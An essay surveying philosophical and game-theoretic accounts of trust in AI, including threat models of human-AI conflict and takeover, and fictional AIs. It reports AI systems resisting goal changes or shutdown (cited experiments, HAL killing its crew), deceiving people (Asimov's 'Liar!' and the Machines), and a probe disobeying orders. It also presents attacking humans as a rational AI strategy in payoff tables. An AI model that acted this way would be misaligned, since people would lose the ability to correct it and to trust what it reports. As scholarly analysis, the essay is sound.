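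1. To trust someone to do something, you must be confident that they will do it, believe them competent and be vulnerable to them. People can stand in this relation to AI.
2. Trust also makes betrayal possible. Things that people merely rely on can only disappoint them.
3. Whether betrayal is possible depends on why the other party acts. They must act from goodwill, or from a normative commitment for which others can hold them responsible.
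4. AI cannot act from goodwill. It feels nothing, so it cannot be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it.
5. AI cannot bear responsibility for a commitment. That responsibility lies with the people who develop, deploy and use it.
6. Some theorists ignore motives and treat trust as a rational prediction. AI would qualify on their account, but they are describing reliance.

Ryan concludes that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, and recommends the phrase "reliable AI". He illustrates the point with Herman Tavani's imaginary robot chauffeur, Johnny Bot, which will not drive through a red light when Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down but admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its programming left it no freedom to do anything else.

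The argument is valid, but several of its premises are open to doubt. The account of goodwill comes largely from Jones's 1996 paper, and she had abandoned that theory by 2012. Ryan also limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. An agent that both renames files and negotiates with a supplier is not narrow in that sense. This does not show that the agent cares about anyone, but showing that it can't would require a separate argument.

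Ryan gives a good practical reason for the premise about responsibility. If a car maker could blame its software for a crash, it would have less reason to make the car safe. But this is a reason to hold companies responsible, and we can do that and still trust what they deploy. An employer can be liable for an employee's mistakes while customers trust the employee. Ryan also needs the claim that software cannot understand an obligation or answer for breaking it, which is how it differs from an employee.

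His argument depends most on its last premise, which rules out the predictability view by definition. In support, he takes from Onora O'Neill the observation that competent people with the same evidence should come to agree on how reliable someone is but need not agree on whether to trust them. That is true, but Coleman's condition also explains it, since two people who agree about the odds may have different amounts to lose.

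### Trusting the product or the people behind it

One way to answer Ryan is to find something that can take the place of a motive. The contract that Jacovi and colleagues describe could do this, since a system can keep to a contract without caring about anyone. Simion and Kelp, in Mitja Kara's summary, use function in a similar way. They consider an AI system trustworthy if it reliably fulfils its intended function within ethically acceptable limits. Ryan would say that both proposals still describe reliability.

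Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, argues that people feel entitled to have a machine work, beyond predicting that it will, because that is what it is for. His evidence is how they react to failure. If Ines merely thought it 99% likely that her computer would save a document, losing it should only puzzle her somewhat and lower her estimate. In fact she would be angry at the computer. A gambler who has bet on heads has no reason to be angry at a coin for landing tails, since it was never supposed to land heads. But he might fairly be annoyed with a coin that a vending machine won't accept, because the coin was supposed to work there.

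Nickel claims only that this attitude exists, and he leaves open whether it is justified in the deepest sense. He thinks it leads to anger and frustration, which he distinguishes from betrayal. The attitude therefore falls between Ryan's two categories, because people hold machines to a standard that no machine has promised to meet.

*Caveat usor* (2023) takes another middle position. It argues that some forms of trust require motives or a moral standing that current AI lacks, but that another form is an unquestioning attitude. You trust people or objects in this sense when you stop asking whether they are doing their job. Many people treat software this way, though Luhmann would classify much of this as confidence rather than trust.

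The other main reply is that people who say they trust an AI system really trust those who make and run it. Ryan accepts this. He says eBay's users rely on its website and algorithms but trust the company and its staff to deal with fraud. In *Trustworthy humans and machines*, Degli-Esposti and Arroyo compare the difference between trustworthiness and dependability to the difference between writing a policy and applying it. They want trustworthy people to write a system's security policy on behalf of users who cannot check it, and treat dependability as a property of the system.

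Philosophers disagree about whether a company is the right sort of thing to trust. Baier and Jones both thought it was. When Jones wrote that people can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", by artificial agents she meant firms and government bodies. Hawley was sceptical, because she doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, accepts that Hawley's arguments shift the burden of proof, and tries to meet it with an account based on commitments. Companies do at least make explicit commitments, and customers complain when companies break them.

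Even so, trust in a company cannot replace all trust in its product. Nickel points out that when he turns the key in his Honda, he relies on the ignition to fire. Honda's employees do not make it fire, so he can't be trusting them to do so. The developer of an AI agent is even further removed from what it does. The developer does not know what Ines's folder contains and will not choose which files to merge. She can trust the developer to have tested the agent, to describe its faults honestly and to put things right afterwards, but she still has to decide whether to leave the agent alone with the records.

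### Whether AI is too alien to predict

Ryan concedes that people can predict AI well enough to rely on it. In Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works* (2023), Mark Bailey denies even this. He accepts that trust requires people to act both predictably and as they should, and he argues that AI meets neither requirement.

He argues that AI is unpredictable, partly because neural networks can have trillions of parameters. Nobody can look through these numbers and find out why a self-driving car swerved, whereas a human driver could explain the choice. People can also largely predict each other because they share the experience of being human, which they don't share with AI. In his view, this makes AI "alien". He also argues that AI doesn't respond to norms as people do. People adjust their conduct to ethical standards and to what others think of them, while an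 AI system works from a picture of the world that its training has largely fixed.

The first argument conflates explaining with predicting. People predicted the tides long before they understood gravity, and a doctor may know that a drug works without knowing how. An explanation would help with cases unlike any seen before, but a system can be predictable without one. The second argument is out of date, because chatbots now adjust to people's reactions, for example by changing an answer when a user objects that it is rude or unfair. This doesn't show that they adjust because they recognise a norm, and Bailey's doubt on that point is the same as Ryan's.

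Bailey also warns that AI systems may come to act too fast for people to intervene, leaving "no option other than to trust AI". In Baier's terms, people would have to rely on AI, like the customers of the shop with the poisoned food.

### Expecting to lose at chess

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has used chess to show how behaviour can be unpredictable in one way and predictable in another. Suppose you play against someone much stronger than you. If you could predict all their moves, you could choose the same moves yourself and play at least as well as they do, so some of their moves must surprise you. You can still be almost certain that you will lose. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who noticed how hard it is to write a character much more intelligent than the author.

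Chess ratings make the point in numbers. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. The ratings come entirely from past results. They contain no information about openings, style or any particular move.

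Bailey's alien could therefore be predictable where it matters. But to predict the result of a chess game, you need to know what the player is trying to do as well as how skilled she is. If a grandmaster is playing her six-year-old son and wants him to win, the sensible bet is on the boy, despite her skill. Whether a player's greater skill helps or endangers you also depends on whether she wishes you well.

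Chess is also unusually well defined. The rules specify what counts as a win, count every win the same however the player achieves it, and forbid knocking over the board. Ines's instruction to tidy a folder does not define success or rule out any methods. An agent might leave the folder in perfect order after uploading her clients' tax returns to a file-sorting website. To be comfortable with actions she cannot foresee, she needs some assurance about the kinds of action the agent will not take.

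### Competence and alignment

Something close to this division between skill and aim appears in the best-developed reply to the sceptics. For Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants*, justified trust is a function of competence and alignment. Users need the assistant to be able to do the job, and they need its interests, values or incentives to fit their own. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a longer study from the same year by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), applies the same division to developers, which gives Ines four things to ask:

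| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Can it merge files without losing any? | Does it work toward what she wants? |
| The developer | Can the company test it properly and fix its faults? | Does the company gain when she does well, or when she becomes dependent on it? |

The answers call for different kinds of evidence. Gabriel and colleagues want developers to build in safeguards that keep users' trust calibrated, and to publish evidence for their claims about an assistant. They also want regulators and civil society to hold developers to account and to give users a way to seek redress.

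Alignment plays the role that goodwill plays in Baier's theory, without requiring the assistant to feel anything. However, Manzini and colleagues group "interests, values or incentives" together in their abstract, and the enemy cases suggest keeping them apart. The sexist employer's incentives are aligned with his staff's interests as long as the sanctions last, whereas Tomás's values stay aligned with Ines's even when a pipe bursts and nobody is watching. An assistant whose alignment depends on incentives is predictable only while those incentives last.

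### Does predicting aims save the predictability view?

A defender of the predictability view can restate it to say that trusting someone means expecting their aims in the matter at hand to lead them to act as you hope, including in situations you have not thought of. This version correctly implies that Ines trusts Tomás, although he surprises her, and that the smuggler does not trust the officer, although he can predict the officer's timing to the minute.

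Restating the view this way also seems to concede Baier's point. Baier said that trust is reliance on another person's goodwill, and the restated view requires a belief that the other party is aiming at something good for you. There seems to be little difference between the two when the other party is a friend.

An AI system can have an aim, in the sense that matters for forecasting, without having feelings. The restated view therefore accepts Baier's point that regular behaviour is not enough for trust, but rejects Ryan's conclusion that AI cannot be an object of trust because it cannot care. Whether anyone can infer an AI system's aims from its behaviour is a separate and harder question.

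Hawley's theory is harder to explain in terms of prediction. Suppose two neighbours are equally fond of Ines and equally likely to water her plants while she is away, but only one promised to do it. If the plants die, she has a complaint against only that neighbour, although her forecasts for the two were identical. Knowing more about their aims would not explain the difference, because the complaint is about what that neighbour owed her.

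Predicting aims thus covers the part of trust needed to decide whether to hand over a job, but not the part needed to decide who has wronged whom when the job goes badly. Among people, both parts usually concern the same person. When Ines hands her records to an agent, they may concern different parties, because she is predicting the agent's aims, but any apology or compensation will have to come from the company that sold it to her.

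## The view that incentives and binding commitments must come before trust

Ines can expect the company that sold her the agent to pay for lost records, because a court can order it to. She doesn't need to know anyone there or believe that they wish her well. Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Trust* (2023), calls this social trust, which only requires knowing that something stops a stranger from misbehaving. He contrasts it with interpersonal trust, in which people trust their friends' intentions.

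Schneier lists four things that make people trustworthy: morals, concern for reputation, law and security technology. Morals and reputation support interpersonal trust, while law and technology support social trust and work among far more strangers. Driving a taxi, for example, used to be one of the most dangerous jobs in the United States. Uber now tracks both driver and passenger, so neither needs to know what the other is like.

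The incentives view holds that these safeguards must come before trust. It does not deny that trust involves prediction, and Schneier equates social trust with reliability and predictability.

Schneier expects people to mistake conversational AI for a friend when it is a service. An assistant might recommend a hotel because the hotel pays the AI company a commission, making the assistant a "double agent". He wants the law to require AI companies to act in their users' interests, as it already requires of doctors and lawyers. This works only if a court can always identify a person or company responsible for the AI system. Schneier thought that would be true for the near future, but perhaps not forever. If an AI system could escape its owner's control, its relations with people would be more like those between states, which have no court above them.

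### Fear without an enforcer

In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), John Herz named the problem such states face. Groups that fear attack acquire power to protect themselves. This makes other groups less secure, so they arm too, and none feels safe enough to stop.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, points out that private citizens can usually protect themselves without threatening others. Window bars, for example, alarm only burglars. But before the First World War, Britain could not build a navy large enough to protect its shipping without also threatening Germany's trade and colonies. Ines's backups are like window bars, since they protect her records without threatening anyone. An off switch is more like the navy if the AI system has aims of its own, because whoever holds the switch can prevent the system from achieving them.

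Fear of being struck first can cause violence that neither side wants. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because the other might, and each knows the other is reasoning the same way.

Jervis thinks the cost of being exploited contributes most to the dilemma. He uses Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today may chase a passing rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, as an island, could wait to see whether trouble on the Continent became dangerous, but Austria could not because it had strong neighbours.

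Fear can also keep people from noticing that cooperation is possible. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did.

### Two games

Two games show when expecting the other player to cooperate is enough reason to cooperate. In both, each player cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do. The games differ only in what a player gets by defecting against a cooperator.

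| Your payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| You defect, in the assurance game | 3 | 2 |
| You defect, in the prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

In the assurance game, both players like mutual cooperation best. In this example, it is worth 4 to each player, exploiting the other is worth 3, mutual defection is worth 2, and being exploited is worth 0. If you think the other player will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 4p on average and defecting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above 2/3. Two players who each put the other's chance of cooperating at 60% will therefore both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. If being exploited were worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 1/2. Britain had this advantage over Austria, since being exploited would have hurt it less.

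In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting even when certain that the other will cooperate. Defecting yields 5 instead of 4 against a cooperator and 2 instead of 0 against a defector. Trust in the sense of a confident expectation can't make cooperating the better choice, so the game itself has to change.

Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose both players cooperate until one defects, after which both defect from then on. If each round is followed by another with probability q, continued cooperation is worth 4/(1 − q), while defecting now is worth 5 + 2q/(1 − q). Cooperation is better when q is above 1/3.

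Another possibility is a fine, f, for anyone who defects. A fine above 1 makes exploiting a cooperator worse than cooperating, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Cooperating is then the better choice if p is above 2 − f, so a fine of 1.5 lowers the required p to one half. Weaker enforcement can therefore reduce the trust people need, and a fine above 2 removes the need altogether because cooperating is then better whatever the other player does.

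### Signals that reassure

Players often don't know which of these games the other is playing. Asking doesn't help much, because a player who plans to exploit you will also promise to cooperate. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that players can reassure each other with costly signals, actions that an untrustworthy player would be unwilling to take. His central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players will.

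As a simplified example, suppose half of all players are trustworthy, with the assurance payoffs, and half are untrustworthy, with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The chance of meeting a cooperator is then at most one half, so trustworthy players refuse to cooperate in a single round. Now suppose the players split their dealings into an opening round and a main round. Trustworthy players cooperate in the opening round, then cooperate in the main round only with those who cooperated in the opening. An untrustworthy player can defect at once, or cooperate in the opening and defect in the main round. The results depend on how much of the total is at stake in the opening.

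| Share at stake in the opening | Trustworthy player: cooperate or defect in the opening | Untrustworthy player: cooperate or defect in the opening | Does the opening separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.6 or 2.2 | 2.9 or 2.6 | No, both cooperate |
| 60% | 2.4 or 2.3 | 2.6 or 2.9 | Yes |
| 80% | 2.2 or 2.4 | 2.3 or 3.2 | No, both defect |

A trustworthy player will risk up to two thirds of the stakes on the opening move, but an untrustworthy player will risk at most half. An opening move that risks an amount between these limits therefore shows that the player is trustworthy. A smaller risk doesn't show this, because an untrustworthy player would take it too, and a larger one is too dangerous even for a trustworthy player.

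Kydd applies his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, for instance, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops without demanding anything in return. A leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have been reluctant to make such a cut.

Offensive realists are less hopeful. As Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe their position, states must assume the worst about each other and so end up in conflict even when neither side means any harm. In the example above, this is true if distrust is deep enough. When fewer than two players in seven are trustworthy, no size of opening works, because untrustworthy players would accept any risk that trustworthy players would accept.

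*Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), by the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues, describes what happens when reassurance succeeds. Groups of states come to have "dependable expectations" of settling their disputes peacefully. The United States and Canada, for example, stopped fortifying their border. For countries that keep separate governments, the book lists three main conditions: compatible political values, the ability to respond to each other's needs without violence, and mutual predictability of behaviour. This account fits the predictability view fairly well, but among these states predictability comes with institutions and habits that make war unattractive.

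### Why conflict between humans and AI might be the default

Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to AI systems with roughly human abilities in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They assume that the systems have goals that partly conflict with people's and can anticipate what people will do. Humans and AIs each choose to attack or ignore the other side. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. Human attacks include shutting a system down or retraining it to have different goals. In each cell below, the human payoff comes first.

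| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so they end up with 1000 each when they could have had 3000.

Salib and Goldstein derive these payoffs from current law, which treats AI systems as property. If a system's goals overlap with a company's by 40% and a new system's would overlap by 80%, the company has good reason to replace the old one, and the police would support the company if the old system resisted. A system that foresees this has reason to resist, since it can't achieve its goals after the company deletes it. A limited attack would invite retaliation, so each side has reason to make its attack decisive.

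Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect people to shut them down. A right not to be deleted could help in some cases. In Salib and Goldstein's version, people still make AIs work mostly for human purposes but treat them less harshly. AIs get a payoff of 1500 if they obey and 1000 if they fight, while people get 3500 under this arrangement and 3000 if they leave AIs alone. Neither side then gains by changing its behaviour.

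This peace is fragile, however. If a one-sided attack were worth 3999 instead of 5000, people would have to give up at least 1000 of it to make obedience attractive to AIs, and would be left with less than the 3000 they could get by leaving AIs alone. People also lose whatever the right gives AIs, so AIs would expect people to withdraw it when AI labour became more valuable. Treating AIs more kindly could even make people less safe. If people stopped exploiting AIs altogether, the AIs could get 5000 by attacking and only 3000 by continuing to cooperate.

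### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use for its own purposes. A contract makes this exchange possible because a party that takes the vaccine and withholds the computing time will lose in court. Property rights prevent others from seizing what the AI earns, and the right to sue prevents them from forcing a bargain on the AI by threatening to destroy it.

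An agreement not to destroy each other would be useless, because a serious breach would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead rely on a long series of small deals. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals give each side more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. Trade also makes people and AIs jointly richer, whereas protection from harm only transfers benefits from one to the other.

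The evidence that trade discourages violence comes from relations between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims once traded. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares.

The model leaves out the possibility that trade ends or that future gains matter less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would, in general, only increase the number of deals required. But if each deal had a 0.1% chance of being the last, the expected total would be 3/0.001, or 3000, however long the parties planned to trade. To exceed 5000, the chance would have to be below 0.06%. The limit would be looser if each deal were worth more, but the proposal works only if both sides expect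 the relationship to last.

Even then, contract rights do not make trust unnecessary. As Salib and Goldstein recognise, the new game is a stag hunt, or assurance game, in which each side should still attack if it expects the other to. A moderate fine changes the prisoner's dilemma in the same way. If long-run trade is worth 6000 to each side, cooperation is worthwhile when the chance that the other will cooperate is above one half. If trade is worth 10,000, a chance above one sixth is enough.

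A draft essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *From Conflict to Coexistence*, objects that "humanity" is not a single player. Companies, governments and international bodies have different incentives, and an advanced AI system would deal with particular ones. The essay also considers how much the two sides already depend on each other. With moderate dependence, people prefer peace, but the AI system gets 4000 by attacking peaceful humans and only 3500 by leaving them alone, so both sides attack. If the system relies heavily on people to maintain its data centres, it gets 3000 by attacking and 4000 by keeping the peace, which makes the situation an assurance game. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the AI must depend on people as well as people on the AI.

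### Why bargaining might fail

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be a deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a standard model from political science to ask what might prevent humans and AIs from reaching one. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources in dispute. Each side expects to get 40% of the resources by fighting, so both would be better off with any division that gives each of them more than that.

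A deal may be impossible if the sides disagree about who would win a war. If AIs think they have a 70% chance and people think they have a 60% chance, the AIs will demand at least 56% of the resources and the people at least 48%, which adds up to 104%. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AIs because they have no past war to learn from and test scores reveal little about military strength. People may also be slow to accept that an AI system can fight at all.

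Changes in power can prevent a deal even when both sides agree on who is likely to win a fight. Suppose that AIs have a 30% chance of winning now but will have an 80% chance after their next improvement. If people fight now, they can expect 56% of the resources in every period from then on. If they wait, AIs will be able to demand at least 64%, leaving people with at most 36%. With four or more periods to consider, people would do better to fight now even if AIs gave up everything in the current period. AIs might sincerely promise not to use their future strength, but nothing would force them to keep that promise.

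For the same reason, it is hard to compromise over an off switch or limits on self-improvement. Any concession changes the balance of power and therefore what each side can demand later.

Goldstein's last concern is that a war between humans and AIs would be hard to limit. Schelling observed that enemies often stop at obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons, without a formal agreement. Many of these boundaries depend on symmetry. For example, each side spares the other's civilians partly to protect its own. AIs may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may be in human cities.

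Goldstein's proposals include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and more trade. He also suggests giving AIs a physical territory, perhaps in Antarctica, to create a border that both sides could recognise.

### Power, courts and stable aims

The most serious objection to Salib and Goldstein's proposal is that AI systems may become too powerful to need people. Salib and Goldstein respond that people could still have a comparative advantage in some work. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of billable work, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. An AI system that is better than people at everything might likewise pay people to maintain its computers so that it can use its scarce computing power for something it values more.

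Whether trade restrains an AI system depends on what the system is short of. A system short of advanced chips may benefit from hiring people, since they don't need chips to live. But people do need energy, and a system short of energy might prefer to let them die and use their share. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would not restrain a system that could easily win a war and had no use for human work.

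Their proposal could also make things worse by giving a moderately powerful system time and money to become overwhelmingly powerful. They would therefore not grant AIs rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, and would penalise AIs that acquired weapons or political influence. They also suggest an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced chips, which would hurt AIs more than people. These measures might preserve the balance, but AIs could see them as preparations for an attack, which would recreate the security dilemma.

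Another objection is that a contract restrains only a party that needs or fears the courts. An AI system that could seize computers without consequences would not need a judge to award it computing time. Salib and Goldstein reply that the courts only have to enforce the small deals, and that the value of future deals is what makes peace attractive. Critics could also say that if trade is so valuable, people and AIs will trade regardless of the law. Salib and Goldstein answer that the law currently prevents this, because an AI system's owner can confiscate anything it earns. They add that even if legal rights did not change the payoffs, granting them would show AIs that people intended to cooperate.

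AI systems may also lack aims stable enough for incentives and binding commitments to work. The preferences a language model expresses can vary with the wording of a question, and its developer can retrain it. A promise of computing time next year is worth little to a system whose aims may have changed by then. If a thousand copies of the system are running, it is also unclear which of them made the contract.

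Salib and Goldstein's argument requires only that AIs respond to incentives as if they had goals, whether or not they are conscious. They cite experiments in which models resisted attempts to change their goals, and suggest that copies with identical goals could act as one party. Such resistance is some evidence that a model has a goal, but not that the goal will last for years. A company's goals also change when new managers arrive, but its contracts still bind it because it keeps its legal identity and assets. To bind AI systems in a similar way, the law would need a rule for which copies and versions count as the same party. Unstable goals would also weaken the case for expecting conflict, since a system whose goals soon change has less reason to plan a war.

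### Whether AI systems can trust humans

Because cooperation depends on what both sides expect, AI systems would also need reason to believe that people will keep their promises. The historical record is mixed. Salib and Goldstein point to factory farming as evidence that people rarely grant costly protections out of kindness. But American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who cannot vote, and few governments tax these groups so heavily that their rights become worthless. An AI system that learned from this record would have better reason to expect people to keep agreements they profit from than ones they make out of kindness.

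Timing also matters, because a promise to a powerful system might only reflect fear, and people would have reason to break it if they regained the advantage. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting rights as soon as AI systems can use them sensibly, while people could still take the benefits of the systems' work without granting any. Granting rights this early would be a costly signal of the kind Kydd describes.

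Developers have so far made much smaller commitments. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so a retired model could later be brought back if they are preserved. The company also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record their preferences about future models, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences.

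On Salib and Goldstein's account, these commitments protect models from harm but do not provide a basis for trade, and they do not let a model own anything or take anyone to court. Storing weights is also cheap for a large company. This makes the promise a weak signal of goodwill but easier to believe, since Anthropic would gain little by breaking it. Promises that cost more to keep are harder to rely on. Salib and Goldstein mention researchers who said they left OpenAI's alignment team in 2024 because the company had gone back on its commitments to safety research.

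An AI system would also have trouble telling whether a promise was real. Developers test models in invented situations, and Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 constitution for Claude that it has to balance such tests against its wish to be honest with the model. A model offered something in return for admitting hidden goals may reasonably suspect another test. A developer could make such offers more credible by never making false ones and by publishing a record of those it has honoured. It could also place the payment with an independent trustee legally bound to deliver it.

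## How stories build and break trust between humans and AI

An AI system cannot read its developer's mind to tell whether a promise is sincere, and the developer has trouble reading the system's. A novelist or film-maker can show the audience both minds. By the end of most stories, the audience knows what the machine wanted and whether people were right to trust it, so fiction is a convenient place to compare the three positions.

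Trust also makes good drama because it is a prediction that later events can prove wrong, and because an audience can see it in what characters do, such as handing over a key or turning their back to someone.

| Work | What people expect, and why | What they could lose | What changes their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov's robot stories (from 1940) | Robots will not harm them, because built-in laws forbid it | Their lives, and later control of the world economy | They find that the laws have consequences nobody foresaw |
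| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | The ship's computer will not make mistakes, because its model never has | Their lives and the mission | One wrong fault report |
| *Alien* (1979) | The science officer is a human colleague who will protect the crew | Their lives | Secret orders from their employer |
| *Aliens* (1986) | Ripley expects an android to betray her, because the last one did | Her life and a child's | The android's conduct |
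| Martha Wells's *The Murderbot Diaries* (from 2017) | A security robot will protect them, because a device punishes disobedience | Their lives | They learn that the device is off, then reconsider what the robot has done |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | Ava will escape with Caleb, because she seems to love him | His life | Nothing, until she leaves him locked in |
| Vernor Vinge's "Long Shot" (1972) | A space probe will complete its mission, because its makers built and tested it for that | Humanity's last chance of survival | The probe disobeys an order and turns out to be right |

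### Laws that surprise the people who wrote them

Asimov's three laws of robotics sound as if they would make robots predictable. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. But the newsletter The Honest Broker remarks that Asimov devised so many complications and trade-offs among the laws that some of the stories resemble logic problems in software development.

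In "Runaround" (1942), two engineers on Mercury will die unless they get selenium to repair their protection against the sun. They send a robot called Speedy to a selenium pool, but it circles the pool instead. Speedy was expensive, so its makers had strengthened the third law (self-preservation), and one of the engineers had given the order casually, which weakened the second law (obedience). If the order pulls Speedy toward the pool with a constant strength O, and the danger pushes it back with a strength D(r) that grows as the distance r shrinks, Speedy gets stuck at the distance where D(r) = O. Anyone who knew the two strengths could have predicted this, but nobody had thought to compare them.

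One of the engineers, Powell, solves the problem by walking out into the deadly heat where Speedy can see him. The first law outweighs the other two at any distance, so Speedy comes to rescue him. Neither of them has been in this situation before, but Powell can risk his life on a prediction of what Speedy will do because he knows what matters most to Speedy. This supports the version of the predictability view that is about aims.

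Other stories are about what the laws mean. The mind-reading robot in "Liar!" (1941) counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear. It falsely tells the psychologist Susan Calvin that the man she loves also loves her. The robot is following the laws as it understands them, but its users understand them differently.

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots keep pulling workers away from harmless doses of radiation, so the makers remove the words about inaction from the first law of a few robots. Calvin sees that a modified robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

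Asimov's laws are the kind of restraint that the incentives view requires, and they work better than any court could, because a robot cannot choose to break them and accept the punishment. People in the stories mostly live safely among robots, which gives the view some support. But the stories also show that a restraint reassures people only as far as they understand how a machine will apply it. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the Machines that run the world economy conclude that humanity would come to harm without them, so they deliberately make small errors to reduce the influence of people who oppose them. Calvin welcomes this, although it means that people no longer control their own future.

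### Two spacecraft that depart from the plan

In *2001*, the computer HAL 9000 tells an interviewer that no computer of its model has ever made a mistake. It later predicts that a part that aims the ship's antenna will fail within 72 hours. The astronauts Bowman and Poole fetch the part, test it and find nothing wrong. Mission control tells them that, according to an identical computer on Earth, HAL has made an error. HAL replies that the disagreement must be due to human error.

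After s successes and f failures, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success next time at (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), so one mistake after many successes should make little difference. After 1,000 correct reports the chance is about 99.9%, and one wrong report lowers it to about 99.8%. Yet Bowman and Poole agree that if HAL is wrong about the part, they will have to disconnect it. This is reasonable because they trusted HAL in the belief that it could not make mistakes, not because they had counted its successes, and a single mistake refutes that belief. HAL's denial makes matters worse because HAL either cannot detect its own errors or will not admit them.

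HAL reads the astronauts' lips as they discuss disconnecting it, then kills everyone on board except Bowman. As in a security dilemma, the step they take to protect themselves puts them in danger. Arthur C. Clarke's novel, written alongside the film, explains HAL's motive. The planners had ordered HAL to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, which conflicted with its commitment to the truth, and it regarded disconnection as death. HAL's perfect record came from computers that nobody had told to lie or threatened to switch off. The film therefore counts against trusting a record alone and supports the incentives view, because HAL had an aim that the astronauts were about to block.

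Bowman removes the modules responsible for HAL's higher functions and leaves those that keep the ship running. The roboticist Robin Murphy uses the scene in Chapter 3 of *Robotics Through Science Fiction* (2019) to explain why engineers put different functions on separate processors. The scene also illustrates distrust that applies to one task and not another, since Bowman still depends on the computer for air.

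Vinge's story also has a machine that overrules people, but this time the machine is right. The probe, Ilse, is passing close to the sun when Earth orders it to fire its engines. Ilse calculates that the order has come 13 seconds too early. Asking Earth would take at least 16 minutes, but Ilse has only four seconds to decide, so it ignores the order and waits.

In Murphy's reading of this scene, published in the journal *Science Robotics* and reported by the magazine Cosmos, the ship seems to have gone rogue until it explains that it had no time to consult anyone, which dispels the distrust. In her own summary of the article, Robotics Through Science Fiction's *Explainable robotics in science fiction* (2019), Murphy writes that the lesson of science fiction is not to trust robots, but that explanation may make trust possible. The text of "Long Shot" fits this reading poorly, because Ilse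 explains nothing. Ilse is vindicated by the result and by Earth's discovery that its own figures were wrong. Earth acknowledges its navigation error in passing and punishes several of the people responsible, but nobody thanks the probe because its makers do not believe that it could appreciate thanks.

Explanations can make people trust real robots more, according to an experiment described in the same Cosmos article. Mark Edmonds and colleagues trained a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps and gave five groups different explanations of what it was doing. People who saw the robot's decisions shown step by step as symbols trusted it more than people who saw no explanation, a written summary or only the readings from its touch sensors. But the sensors were vital to the robot's success, so an explanation can increase trust without describing what makes a machine work well.

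Ilse's makers had better grounds for trusting the probe than an explanation. For more than a year they tested it in orbit, often disabling its jets or degrading parts of its mind in the middle of an exercise. They also designed it to fear only leaving the mission unfinished. Once Ilse is out of range, no court or off switch can reach it, so the incentives view gives them no reason to trust it. Nor can they foresee every problem. They wrongly judge that regular checks would damage part of Ilse's memory, and after some centuries it forgets what the mission is for. However, they have hidden a spare memory on board in case of dangers they had not imagined, and Ilse finds it by looking for a way to finish the job. Of all these works, "Long Shot" most clearly supports the idea that trust is a prediction of aims.

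A reader of "Long Shot" knows that the order was early because Vinge says so. Max Barry's novel *Providence* (2020) gives no such assurance. As Murphy describes it in *Robotics Through Science Fiction* (2022), the AI that runs a warship is either carrying out a brilliant long-term plan that its crew cannot follow or making disastrous mistakes, and the people aboard cannot tell which.

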